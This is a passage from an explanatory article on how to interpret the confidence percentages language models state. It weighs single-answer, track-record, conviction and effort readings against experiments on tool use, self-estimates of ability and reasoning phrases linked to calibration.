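The *single-answer reading* fits some models on some questions. When Fable 5 had only the relevant documents to search, a user who took its "95%" at face value would have been about right, but would have overestimated GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 16 points. Whether a figure is well below what the model usually states is probably a better guide than the exact number. For example, an 80% from GPT-5.6 Sol about a document is a warning sign.

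The *track-record reading* fits poorly, because a model doesn't use graded past answers when it generates a percentage. Its estimates of its general ability may also be poor. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of AI capabilities. These quick experiments tested estimates of general ability, not confidence in particular answers. Someone else can still compile a track record by grading the answers afterwards, as Sánchez did.

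None of these studies tested whether the stated percentage matches the share of correct claims in a reply or the share of sources that agree. The consistency that Yax and colleagues measured is agreement among a model's own possible answers, not among sources.

The *conviction reading* has the most direct support, from Kumaran's experiment and from the higher figures models give to their own answers. It fits small models less well, because if a model states the maximum nearly every time, the number can't show which answers it is most likely to stick with.

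The *effort reading* fits the evidence worst. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 5.8 searches and other tool calls per question with the relevant documents and 18.4 with the full folder, but its average stated confidence was about 98% both times. Fable 5 went from 7.0 tool calls to 16.1, and its average stated confidence fell from about 92% to 88%. Both models worked harder with the full folder because the evidence was harder to find, and their answers were right less often.

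*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also gives evidence against the effort reading, although it mainly measured token probabilities rather than stated percentages. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues searched the reasoning of seven open models for phrases that went with high or low confidence in the final answer. Phrases about checking for mistakes tended to go with lower confidence, while "maybe" and "perhaps" went with higher confidence. It is unclear whether the phrases themselves caused these differences. Telling the small model Phi-4 mini to avoid phrases linked to high confidence cut its expected calibration error from 0.285 to 0.128, but telling it to use them cut the error almost as much, to 0.132.
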